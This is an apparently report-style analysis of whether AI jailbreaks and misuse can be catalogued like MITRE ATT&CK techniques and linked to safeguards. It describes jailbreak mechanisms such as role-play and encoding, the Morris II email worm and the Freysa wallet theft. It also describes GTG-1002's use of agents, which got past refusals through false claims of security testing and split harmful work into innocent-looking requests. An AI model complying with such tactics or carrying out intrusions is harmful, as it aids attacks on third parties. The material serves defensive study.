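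A table with one row per primitive also leaves out the effect of combining primitives. A safeguard might stop role-play and encoding when each is used alone but fail when an attacker uses both, as in the example of the model that complied only with the composite. There are too many combinations to give each one a row. A developer could test a sample of them, but would have to report the results separately from the table, because each row covers only one primitive.

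Some attacks use no jailbreak technique. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled 110 conversations "No Technique" because the student had simply asked, and seven of those requests succeeded. The fraudster who wants an invoice reminder translated would also belong in this category, so a table that lists only jailbreak techniques would omit that fraud.

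## Whether jailbreaks have stable, observable steps

Jailbreak primitives could supply the rows of a crosswalk, but ATT&CK's rows are useful partly because of what intrusions are like. Stealing passwords from LSASS memory has five properties that make it easier to catalogue and to match with controls:

- The attack passes through separate steps, so a defender can block one of them.
- Each step leaves telemetry, meaning records such as process or login logs.
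- Changing to another technique costs the attacker effort.
- Success is a definite event.
- Several independent parties can observe the attack.

MITRE doesn't require all five, and some ATT&CK entries lack one or more. But CTID's method would be hard to apply if jailbreaks lacked most of them.

### Separate steps

An intruder who wants to use the passwords in LSASS to log on elsewhere must first get into the machine, gain administrator rights and read the memory. A defender who misses the break-in may still stop the theft or the later logins, and different controls apply at each step.

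A jailbreak can consist of a single message. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a study of how detectors perform on new jailbreaks, divides such a message into an exploit, which gets past the refusal, and a payload, which is the harmful request. If the exploit combines role-play with encoding, a defender can't notice the role-play and then prepare for the encoding, because both are in the same message. CrowdStrike (2026), whose taxonomy contains over 200 prompt injection techniques, similarly notes that a single injection incident may combine an indirect route into the model, imitation of the system's own text boundaries and unusual synonyms.

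Some jailbreaks gradually shift what the model will accept over several messages. Each message gives the defender another chance to intervene, but it isn't necessarily a new technique, because an attacker can spread the same persuasion over three messages or thirty.

Attacks on AI agents look much more like intrusions. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describe them with a kill chain of seven stages. One of their examples is Morris II, a worm demonstrated in March 2024 that spreads between AI email assistants:

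| Stage | What happens in Morris II |
|---|---|
| Initial access | An email brings the attacker's instructions into the assistant's input |
| Privilege escalation | A role-playing jailbreak gets the model to ignore its restrictions |
| Reconnaissance | Not used |
| Persistence | The email stays in the database that the assistant searches |
| Command and control | Not used |
| Lateral movement | The assistant copies the instructions into outgoing emails |
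| Actions on objective | The assistant leaks data and sends spam |

A defender could interrupt this attack in several places. Even if the jailbreak works, a rule that stops the assistant from sending email without approval would keep the worm from spreading.

Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They report that at least 21 of the attacks pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction. Their list of incidents supports the higher figure. The three attacks from 2023 had only two or three stages, and several from 2025 had five. Much of the growth probably comes from changes in the targets, since an attack can't persist in an assistant without memory or spread through one that can't send anything.

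Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip or merge the stages in the table, and that one prompt often performs both the injection and the jailbreak. Only one of the 36 attacks, ArtPrompt, is meant to produce harmful content. It disguises a request as a picture made of text characters. Brodt and colleagues count three stages in this attack, but the same disguised text both enters the model's input and gets past the refusal.

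Attacks on agents often have separate steps, while a jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot often does not. But the chatbot still receives the prompt, writes an answer and delivers it in a fixed order, so a developer can put one check on the prompt and another on the answer. A crosswalk could record which check stops a given technique, even when the attacker acts only once.

### Telemetry

Credential dumping leaves records in several places. In *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025), MITRE tells defenders to look for an unusual process that requests full access to LSASS, followed within a few minutes by a memory dump, a new file or a change to the Windows registry. Windows security logs and Sysmon, a monitoring tool for Windows, record these events separately. An intruder who avoids writing a file may still appear in the record of which processes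 opened LSASS.

The main record a chatbot jailbreak leaves is the conversation. In some ways this is better evidence than a Windows log, because it can contain everything the attacker sent and received. But it is hard to tell whether the text is an attack, because novelists also ask models to play characters and programmers paste in encoded text every day.

ATT&CK has the same difficulty with some of its entries. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, define an ambiguous technique as one whose observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. One example is looking up a computer's network settings (T1016), which both intruders and administrators do. Some intruders choose such methods deliberately. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) and partner agencies warned that state-sponsored groups from China and Russia were "living off the land", meaning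 they used tools already on the victim's system to avoid notice.

Even password theft from memory can look like legitimate administration. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *LSASS Memory* notes that an administrator may have a valid reason to access LSASS, the Windows process that holds credentials, in exactly the same way as an attacker. Jailbreaks therefore can't be ruled out of a mapping to security controls just because harmless requests look like them.

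CTID's answer is to add context, of which Feffer and colleagues describe three kinds:

| Context | For an intrusion | A possible counterpart for a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Peripheral | Intelligence about threats to the organisation or its industry | Reports of a jailbreak that is circulating online |
| Chain | Other techniques used before, after or at the same time | The account's other requests |
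| Technique | Who acted, what they did, when and where | The account's type, the exact text, the time and the product used |

The jailbreak column is an extrapolation, but the methods for combining evidence carry over fairly well. Direct correlation raises an alarm only when every event in a set occurs, while loose correlation raises one when enough suspicious events occur around one user or system, in any order. One role-play request about a weapon may come from a novelist, but six requests about the same weapon, each disguised differently, are much harder to explain. This only works if the requests can be connected, so an attacker could defeat it by using several accounts or splitting the work into harmless-looking pieces.

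Context doesn't remove all doubt in conventional security either. CTID's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* sets the standard at a "preponderance of certainty", well short of proof. The project's second phase examined which logs are worth collecting, and *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) rates each source on six measures: how detailed it is, how much data it generates, how quickly it arrives, how hard it is to evade, how many forms of the technique it captures, and how much it reveals about intent. A conversation log should do well on detail and speed, but at a popular AI service it would generate an enormous amount of data, nearly all of it from people doing nothing wrong.

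Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose looking for new kinds of evidence in AI systems: suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and modified training scripts. These could help detect tampering with a model, but a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, datasets or training scripts.

Jailbreaks leave telemetry if someone saves the conversation. This telemetry is weaker than that for credential dumping because there is often no second log to check a doubtful reading against. Agents are easier to monitor because the files they open and the messages they send can leave records outside the conversation.

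### The cost of changing technique

Defenders prefer to detect things that attackers can't easily change. In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2014), the security specialist David Bianco used a pyramid diagram to rank what defenders can detect by how much pain detecting it causes the attacker. The table below lists his levels from bottom to top. The last column is an analogy added for this report.

| Level | What the defender recognises | Rough jailbreak counterpart |
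|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The fingerprint of one exact file | The exact text of one prompt |
| IP addresses | The address an attack comes from | The address or account that sends the prompt |
| Domain names | An internet name the attacker has registered | None |
| Network and host artefacts | Traces such as a distinctive file or a typing error | Recurring phrases or formatting |
| Tools | The attacker's software | A shared template, or a program that writes jailbreaks |
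| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The attacker's behaviour | The mechanism, such as role-play or encoding |

A file's hash changes if anyone alters a single character, even by accident, so an attacker can get around a blocked hash with almost no effort. Losing a tool is more serious, because the attacker has to find or build another one, test it and learn to use it. Bianco describes a response team that kept encountering the same tool for more than a year. The attackers could easily change how it communicated over the network, but the team eventually found a distinctive signal in a part that never changed. Behaviour is at the top because it reflects the attacker's training, and retraining takes a lot of effort.

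Even a single technique can be detected at different levels. CTID's analysts started with a rule for detecting LSASS dumping that depended partly on a detail of one version of Mimikatz. The rule scored 2 on their five-point scale for how hard a rule is to evade. They removed that detail and kept the part about which permissions a program requests, which raised the score to 4. They then excluded a trusted system account to reduce false alarms, and the score fell to 3 because an attacker could use that account to avoid detection.

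Mimikatz is easy to replace. According to *The Detection Gap*, a guide for security staff, a file built into Windows can dump LSASS memory just as effectively. Either way, the attacker has to open LSASS, so a rule based on that behaviour can catch both methods.

#### Do intruders keep the same techniques?

There is good evidence that they do. The programme for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), a conference about ATT&CK, includes a talk by Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary. He argues that the "ever-evolving threat landscape" is largely an illusion, because the names of threats change but attackers have mostly used the same small set of techniques for years.

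Red Canary's *Methodology* (2026) reports that, over five years, at least one of the ten most common techniques appeared in 46% of detections among the company's own customers, and at least one of the top twenty in 63%. Dark Reading's *Top 5 Attack Techniques May Be Easier to Detect Than You Think* (2021) reports that the company had earlier found the same pattern in about 20,000 confirmed threats.

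The figures also mean that more than half of detections involved none of the top ten techniques. Red Canary says its data lean towards the early stages of an attack because it tries to stop intruders quickly. It also says that unexpected techniques usually enter its rankings when it starts monitoring a new kind of technology. Both the stability and the change in the rankings therefore partly reflect which attack stages and technologies the company observes.

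Other data show a bigger shift. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) describes a Picus Labs analysis of more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. Encrypting a victim's data, the usual method of ransomware, fell by 38%, while techniques for staying hidden increased. That would change a defender's priorities but wouldn't require new rows, because ATT&CK already listed both the encryption technique and the techniques for staying hidden.

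Nor does persistence prove that changing technique is expensive. Intruders may keep stealing passwords from LSASS simply because it still works.

#### Is a jailbreak's mechanism any harder to change than its wording?

A jailbreak's wording belongs at the bottom of the pyramid, because anyone can paraphrase a prompt and a language model can do it hundreds of times. The mechanism seems to last longer. Brodt and colleagues observe that individual jailbreaks become less effective as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness remains.

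Piet and colleagues measured how quickly jailbreaks changed during 2023, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests. They trained a detector on the first month and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In a stricter comparison, which allowed the detector to wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, weekly retraining cut the misses from 4% to 0.3%. After the first month, the detector labelled the new examples itself, without human help. This could work only because most new jailbreaks looked enough like earlier ones for the detector to recognise them.

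That supports the idea that something more general than the wording stays fairly stable. But Piet and colleagues studied general-purpose jailbreaks written by people, mostly shared online, and assumed that the attackers didn't know about the detector. They also used votes on a website to simulate how often some jailbreaks appeared. Their result applies more to casual users who copy a popular prompt than to someone determined to get past a particular filter.

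More recently, *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied players who attacked one another's defences against prompt injection. It examined 2,688 successful attacks after which the victim changed the defence within a week. Later attacks from the same family succeeded against that victim 52% of the time before the change and 22% after it. Against other defenders, the same families succeeded about a quarter of the time in both periods, so the fall was not simply due to the attacks becoming less effective in general. The before and after figures come from partly different cases, but the fall was similar, from 54% to 24%, in cases with attacks both before and after the change.

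A defender can therefore weaken a whole family of attacks, not just the prompt that got through. The figures don't measure how much effort an attacker needs to switch to another family, which is what the pyramid describes. That effort may be small, because someone who switches from role-play to encoding needs no new server, software or stolen account and can choose from long published lists of alternatives.

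Developers might make jailbreaking harder by responding quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which shows how a developer might argue that its protections are adequate, considers a system that trains away newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. An attacker who finds a jailbreak that works for any request might get only a few answers from it before needing a new one. To test the system, the developer would make many edited versions of a jailbreak and give them to different testers. If a patch stopped only the original wording, the edited versions would still work.

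On this evidence, a jailbreak's mechanism is harder to change than its wording but much easier to change than an intruder's training. It belongs roughly where Bianco puts tools, since losing one is a nuisance but the attacker can usually get another. Blocking a mechanism may therefore do less lasting harm to an adaptable attacker than blocking an ATT&CK technique would.

### A definite success

When an intruder copies credentials from LSASS, the theft happens at a clear point. The attempt may fail, or the copied memory may contain nothing useful, but investigators can usually agree on what would count as success.

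Jailbreaks add two complications that are easy to confuse. First, the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Brodt and colleagues contrast prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into an ordinary input field. They classify only the outcome of SQL injection as deterministic.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), injections succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% on small models but only 0.6% on closed-source ones, so a rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for another. The technique can't be classed simply as working or not working. Each trial still had a definite result, however, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

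The other, more awkward complication is that someone has to judge whether the model's answer was harmful. The model might agree to help and then give useless instructions, or refuse at first and then reveal something dangerous. People can often agree on such cases, as MLCommons's raters did, but an answer can break the rules without helping anyone do harm.

Piet and colleagues count an exploit as a working jailbreak if it gets a model to answer several questions already known to be harmful, whatever the original user wanted. Their second detector tests this by separating the exploit from the payload and attaching it to those questions. The method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, a worse result than the retrained detector's, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. It still needs a way to judge whether each answer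 is harmful.

It is much clearer whether a jailbreak succeeded when the target is an agent. In November 2024, someone used role-play and similar persuasion to get Freysa, an AI agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. We can confirm that transfer without a panel of raters, just as we could confirm that an agent had forwarded a file or deleted a database.

Jailbreaks therefore meet this condition if a table records how often an attack succeeded, on which model and by whose standard, rather than just whether it worked.

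### Independent observers

Many unconnected organisations have seen credential dumping. MITRE's examples range from APT1, a Chinese espionage group described by the security company Mandiant, to the destructive attacks on Poland in December 2025, for which it cites reports by both the national response team CERT Polska and the security company ESET. Different organisations can observe the technique because the evidence is on the victims' machines, and victims can show it to anyone they choose.

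Organisations also combine their observations. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) runs an anonymous repository where they can report techniques they have detected. Splunk's *Macro ATT&CK for a TTP Snack* examines more than 2,400 observations, drawing on reports from Mandiant, Red Canary, CTID and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Such collections overlap, so two that show the same trend may not be independent evidence of it, but the evidence still comes from far more than one company.

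With a jailbreak, the person typing the prompt is the attacker, and often the only other party with a record is the company that runs the model. The company has good reasons not to publish its users' conversations. Piet and colleagues say that testing detectors on providers' real traffic would be the most accurate method, but privacy restrictions make it infeasible, so they relied on public collections. These contain the jailbreaks people chose to share, and an attacker with a valuable jailbreak would probably keep it private.

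There are several partial answers:

- **Providers can publish what they find.** Guru and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, shared some of their results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Outsiders still have to trust the company's choice of cases.
- **Researchers can repeat a published jailbreak.** In this respect jailbreaks are easier to study than intrusions, since nobody needs a victim. Repeating one shows that it works, though not that criminals use it.
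- **Businesses can log their own AI systems.** CrowdStrike recommends that they record prompts and responses, and sells a product that does this. A business that runs a chatbot could then see attacks on it without asking the model's developer.
- **Some prompt injections are on public web pages.** *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found them in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and checked the Internet Archive for older copies. Anyone could repeat the search.

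Public incident databases help less than their size suggests. By March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports had only basic details and that the fields for classifying the incident were often empty. The database also covers all kinds of AI harm, including driverless car accidents. An analyst may be able to tell that something went wrong but not whether a jailbreak was involved, or which one.

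The most difficult case is a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it offline. No provider has a log of that use, and the attacker can delete whatever the machine records. The attacker may not need a jailbreak, because someone with the model's weights can retrain it not to refuse.

If a model writes a fraudulent email, the victim's mail system receives it, and the defender can map the email to phishing in ATT&CK. But the defender has no evidence for a row about how the attacker got the model to write it, and may also not know that a model was involved. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI employ the same techniques as before, only faster, so the work of detecting them is largely unchanged. It also says that defenders have a limited ability to tell AI-assisted attacks from others. Red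 Canary believes it has almost certainly detected many threats that AI helped to create, but it can't say which.

ATT&CK already lists pre-compromise techniques, most of which CTID leaves out of its tables. A jailbreak of a locally run model is in much the same position. Laboratory tests could support listing it in a catalogue, but a defender who sees only the resulting email would have no control to link to it.

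## AI misuse recorded as attack techniques

A company that runs an AI model can see in its own logs who asked for help with an attack and what they asked for. Anthropic used such records to find out how well ATT&CK describes misuse of its model, Claude. In the LLM ATT&CK Navigator study, Guru and colleagues assigned ATT&CK techniques to the activity of accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking.

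ATT&CK describes the individual actions fairly well. It has no way to record that an AI agent combined them, and it was never meant to cover harms such as fraud or biological weapons.

### What the banned accounts were doing

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators identified them. The team wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This produced 13,873 observations, nearly 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version.

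| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Develop Capabilities (T1587), mostly writing malware | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027), hiding code from security tools | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005), collecting files from a computer | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562), such as disabling security software | 54.9% |
| Process Injection (T1055), running code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
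| Any form of lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others | 6.5% |

Most accounts used Claude to help prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to make decisions inside a victim's network. Attacks on Kerberos tickets and cloud infrastructure, both common in ordinary intrusions, were also relatively rare.

Every observation fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues made this likely by including only accounts whose activity was detailed enough to map. An account doing something that ATT&CK doesn't describe would have been harder to include. The percentages also don't represent AI-assisted hacking in general, because they leave out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who used other models.

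In ATT&CK, a technique is something an attacker does during an operation, but in this study it can also be something the attacker asked Claude to write. For example, Guru and colleagues count an account under Process Injection if its user had Claude write injection code, whether or not anyone ran it. The victim can block only an attack that someone carries out, while Anthropic can also stop Claude from writing the code. A crosswalk for misuse would therefore need to record whether the model gave advice, wrote a tool or carried out the attack itself.

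### A risk score that adds its parts

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES):

Score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

Threat covers the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, along with outside intelligence about the attacker. Claude grades skill from the account's prompts and use of tools. Vulnerability measures how much the model can help with the requested harm, with extra points for interfaces that can automate actions. Impact covers actual or potential consequences, as assessed by investigators and safety classifiers.

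Traditional risk formulas multiply these factors, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they wanted to notice cases where one factor is missing. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact, multiplying would give 0 and adding would give 50.

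The other example is an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim. This is a weaker argument for addition because the impact part includes potential consequences, so it needn't be zero.

Because the score adds three parts together, it measures how concerning a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also gives the same total to quite different people, such as a clumsy attacker with obvious intent and a skilled one whose intent is unclear. Anyone choosing a safeguard would want to see the three parts separately.

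The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (r = 0.27), so a linear relationship would explain only about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Technical skill was also only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), and removing it left the accounts in almost the same order.

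The kind of technique mattered more. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Several techniques, including OS Credential Dumping (T1003), were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. But Guru and colleagues say lateral movement and credential dumping carry some of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so part of the difference may come from how they built the score. The numbers are also small. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services such as SSH, a standard way to control another machine.

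The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Yet the most common techniques changed little, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues see a modest shift towards work inside networks, including an 8.9% increase in Account Discovery (T1087), in which an attacker looks for user accounts. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If the rise in risk is real, counting techniques would have missed most of it.

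### GTG-1002

The account holder with the maximum score of 100 was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes is Chinese state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group's operation against about 30 organisations. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025, and investigators confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

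The attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to mostly open-source security tools. Their software broke each attack into tasks, assigned them to separate Claude agents, tracked progress and chose the next tasks based on what the agents found. It made several requests a second at its busiest.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit, getting in and exploring the internal network. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit.

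The operation still depended on people, who chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the use of stolen credentials and the final exfiltration of data. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

Guru and colleagues count 30 techniques across 13 tactics for GTG-1002. Dozens of medium-risk accounts have comparable counts, so a list of techniques doesn't set the group apart. They attribute the group's high score to its use of an agent to connect the stages of the attack and decide what to try next.

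MITRE added its own record of the campaign in version 19 of ATT&CK, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, all ordinary entries such as vulnerability scanning and the use of valid accounts. Ten concern reconnaissance or the preparation of tools and infrastructure.

The two lists differ on lateral movement. MITRE's summary mentions it, but none of MITRE's 26 entries belongs to that tactic. Guru and colleagues record two techniques that do, the use of SSH and the exploitation of remote services. MITRE cites Anthropic's own account of the campaign, so the difference probably comes from how each team read the evidence. A reader who relied on MITRE's list would miss lateral movement, the best marker of high risk in Anthropic's study.

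#### Does orchestration need an entry?

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no identifiers for an agent that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human intervention. They propose new categories that cut across the existing techniques. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE.

Orchestration makes more sense as a cross-cutting category than as another technique, because it is a way of combining techniques. An analyst could attach it as a label to a whole campaign. A single row under one tactic would list it alongside phishing and password theft, as if it were the same kind of thing.

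The label would matter more to an AI developer than to a victim. Access controls work the same way against an agent using a stolen password as against a person, though the victim has less time to react. The developer can look for the orchestration itself, such as an account sending rapid requests that cover several stages of an intrusion. Anthropic is developing detection signals for this kind of behaviour.

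### AI techniques in version 20

MITRE has added AI entries since the version that Guru and colleagues used. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists two that were added in version 19. Query Public AI Services covers attackers who use a chatbot to research targets. Generate Content covers producing text, images, audio or video for an operation, with or without AI.

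The second of these provides a row for the fraudster with the translated invoice reminder. Its sub-technique for written material includes fraudulent financial communications and mentions using AI to translate them into a victim's language. But the entry describes the fraud, which isn't visible in the request.

MITRE went further in version 20, announcing "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" as one of the release's main changes. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees's study guide to version 20, marks the five techniques and four sub-techniques added to the Enterprise matrix. They include Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under the Execution tactic, and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), which is under Stealth and has two sub-techniques.

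With the prompt injection entries, an organisation that uses AI assistants can now record attacks on them in the same catalogue as other intrusions. The entries don't cover the problem Guru and colleagues raise, which is attackers using an AI agent to run their attacks. Two other new techniques appear under later tactics, but even if one of them involved an agent's decisions, a technique tied to particular tactics couldn't describe control of the entire attack.

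GTG-1002 used role-play to get past Claude's refusals. The Direct Prompt Injection entry might cover this if MITRE defines it broadly, and it would then be as broad as ATLAS's single entry for jailbreaks.

The AI-assisted breach in Mexico that MITRE added in version 20 appears to be the case described in *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the attacker broke into several government organisations, using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the operation. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of related material, and Dragos studied the intrusion at a municipal water utility. Outsiders can therefore sometimes document how attackers used a model without relying only on the company that runs it.

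Some of the Navigator study's labels are already out of date. More than half of its accounts fall under Impair Defenses (T1562), but Rees's version 20 matrix doesn't list that entry under the tactics where it would belong. When MITRE split Defense Evasion in version 19, it added narrower entries, including one for disabling or modifying security tools. Someone comparing next year's misuse with this year's would first have to relabel hundreds of accounts.

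### The commonest misuse has no controls

Develop Capabilities, the most common technique in the study, was used by 69% of the accounts. It takes place before a break-in, and its only mitigation in ATT&CK is Pre-compromise. CTID's scoping rule therefore leaves it out of the NIST table, so a defender who looks it up there will find no controls.

This is reasonable for the organisations that use the NIST table, because a future victim can't use access controls or secure settings to stop someone writing malware at home. The victim's defences begin to matter at about the point where the attacker's work becomes most serious. For example, the same table has 21 controls for OS Credential Dumping, which is rare in the study as a whole but more common among its most dangerous accounts.

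An attacker who asks Claude to write malware, however, is doing part of the preparation on Anthropic's systems, where the company can refuse the request, investigate the account or close it. A table of AI safeguards would therefore need to include the stage that CTID leaves out, and its most useful links might be there, at least for models that the developer hosts.

Including that stage would also change what a link means. In the NIST table, a control may prevent an attack on the organisation that installs it, whereas an AI control such as refusing to write malware protects someone else, and only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere.

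### Fraud and influence operations

The Navigator study covers only hacking, but Anthropic also investigates many other kinds of misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop lists the report's seven areas as hacking, fraud, influence operations, surveillance, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. According to an Associated Press story published by WDBO, Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and said they weren't typical. The cases therefore show the range of harms a table would have to cover, but not which harms are most common.

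MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework (F3) catalogues financial fraud in the style of ATT&CK, according to a May 2026 report by iThome's *MITRE*, a Taiwanese news page. F3 breaks fraud into tactics and techniques so that banks' fraud and security teams can describe cases in the same terms. MITRE hopes to extend it to other industries.

F3 could supply rows for some AI misuse, because a scam has recognisable steps whether or not the scammer uses a model. It is less clear what F3 offers for the columns, since iThome describes a shared language for attacks but does not mention a list of countermeasures. CTID's method relied heavily on ATT&CK's mitigations, so analysts using a fraud catalogue without an equivalent would have to start from safeguards instead.

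DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) is a catalogue that tries to cover both attack techniques and responses to them. Volunteers who wanted to treat disinformation as a security problem modelled its predecessor on ATT&CK. DISARM's Red framework lists what the people behind an influence operation do, such as creating fake accounts or adapting a message to an audience, and its Blue framework lists possible responses.

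The Red framework has become the more established half. The European Union's diplomatic service, for example, uses it to describe foreign information campaigns. The Blue framework is less mature, and its entries vary widely, from shared fact-checking databases and games that teach media literacy to regulation of online platforms.

Some of these responses might work well, but they aren't controls that one organisation can install and test. An AI developer can't adopt "platform regulation" as a safeguard, and CTID's rules would exclude it as policy. People who catalogue influence operations can agree on what a fake account is much more easily than on what reduces its influence, because a response's effect depends on platforms, governments and readers.

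An AI table would have the same difficulty. A developer can record that a classifier blocked a request for fifty fake comments, but whether the block prevented harm depends on whether the operator wrote the comments another way and whether anyone would have believed them.

### Biological and sexual-abuse misuse

There doesn't appear to be a public catalogue comparable to ATT&CK for the biological misuse of AI. One reason is that few cases are known. MITRE could base its early techniques on many reported intrusions, but attempts to make biological weapons are rare and governments keep much of the evidence secret.

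Publishing the techniques would also be more dangerous. ATT&CK is useful because its middle level of detail shows defenders what to look for. A list of biological weapons techniques at the same level of detail would explain the steps an attacker has to complete, and might help attackers more than defenders. A developer could keep a detailed list private and publish only broad categories, but outsiders then couldn't check the links between techniques and controls.

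According to the Associated Press story, Anthropic's latest models have stronger restrictions on biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. A table could include such a restriction only if it recorded the subject of a request.

There is also no widely used catalogue of this kind for AI misuse involving child sexual abuse material. Existing classifications mostly describe the material or the type of abuse, which helps police and moderators decide how serious a case is. They cover how the offender used a model in less detail. Generating an image, altering a photograph of a real child and writing messages to a child are different activities with different safeguards.

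Safeguards are also hard to test because many countries prohibit creating this material, often without an exception for researchers. A developer may therefore not be able to measure a safeguard by trying to defeat it. A team could still write broad rows and link them to safeguards by expert judgement, but it would have much less evidence for those links than for links to jailbreaks that researchers can safely repeat.

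### Requests that defenders also make

Many requests are dual-use, meaning the same help can serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose. Someone who asks a model to scan a company's servers for weaknesses may be planning a break-in, or the company may have hired them to find the weaknesses before an attacker does.

Ambiguous techniques already cause this problem for ATT&CK, but a company's defenders can usually ask their own administrators what they were doing. An AI developer has millions of customers and can't easily find out who owns the servers in question.

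Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models automatically block prohibited activities, such as ransomware development. Riskier dual-use work goes through a Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can continue to use the models for it.

The same request can therefore be granted to one person and refused to another. The table cell linking vulnerability scanning to a safeguard needs more than a "yes", because the result depends on who is asking and whether the developer has checked who they are.

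The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. A model that accepts such a claim from the prompt alone has no real protection against people who lie. Verification outside the conversation is harder to fake, although an attacker could still steal a verified account or misuse one obtained honestly.

### Harm split into harmless-looking requests

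An attacker can also divide harmful work into requests that each look acceptable, as GTG-1002's software did systematically. One Claude agent might scan a service, another test a password and another extract data, without any of them having the full plan. Anthropic reports that each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about 0.02%, far too low to justify a ban. If the account makes ten requests of this kind and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024:

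New odds ≈ 1,024 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.10, or a probability of about 9%

That may be enough to have someone investigate, even though no single request was suspicious. The numbers are invented, and the calculation makes detection look easier than it would be. A genuine security tester would also make these requests together, so the later ones would add less evidence than the first. If the attacker spreads the ten requests across ten accounts and nobody connects them, each account stays at about 0.02%.

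A safeguard that examines one request at a time will therefore miss much of this misuse, even if it assesses each request well. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals long enough to begin its campaign, and Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. In response, the company improved its classifiers and began work on early detection of autonomous attacks.

The rows of a crosswalk would also omit the split. Scanning, password testing and data collection each have an ATT&CK technique, but recording only those would leave out that the attacker separated them to deceive the model. Splitting could have its own row, which would need to state whether a linked safeguard examines single requests, whole accounts or activity across several accounts, because a safeguard that examines one may not examine the others.

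## Catalogues of safeguards against AI misuse

AI developers have no shared list of safeguards comparable to NIST 800-53, which CTID used for its columns. But their safeguards are similar to one another, and several organisations have tried to catalogue them.

### The safeguards in use

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually by showing it good refusals or rewarding it for refusing. A developer can also limit the model's knowledge of harmful subjects. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) suggests removing material such as biological sequences from the training data, or using "unlearning" methods to reduce that knowledge after training. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have, but biologists with good reasons to ask also lose the help.

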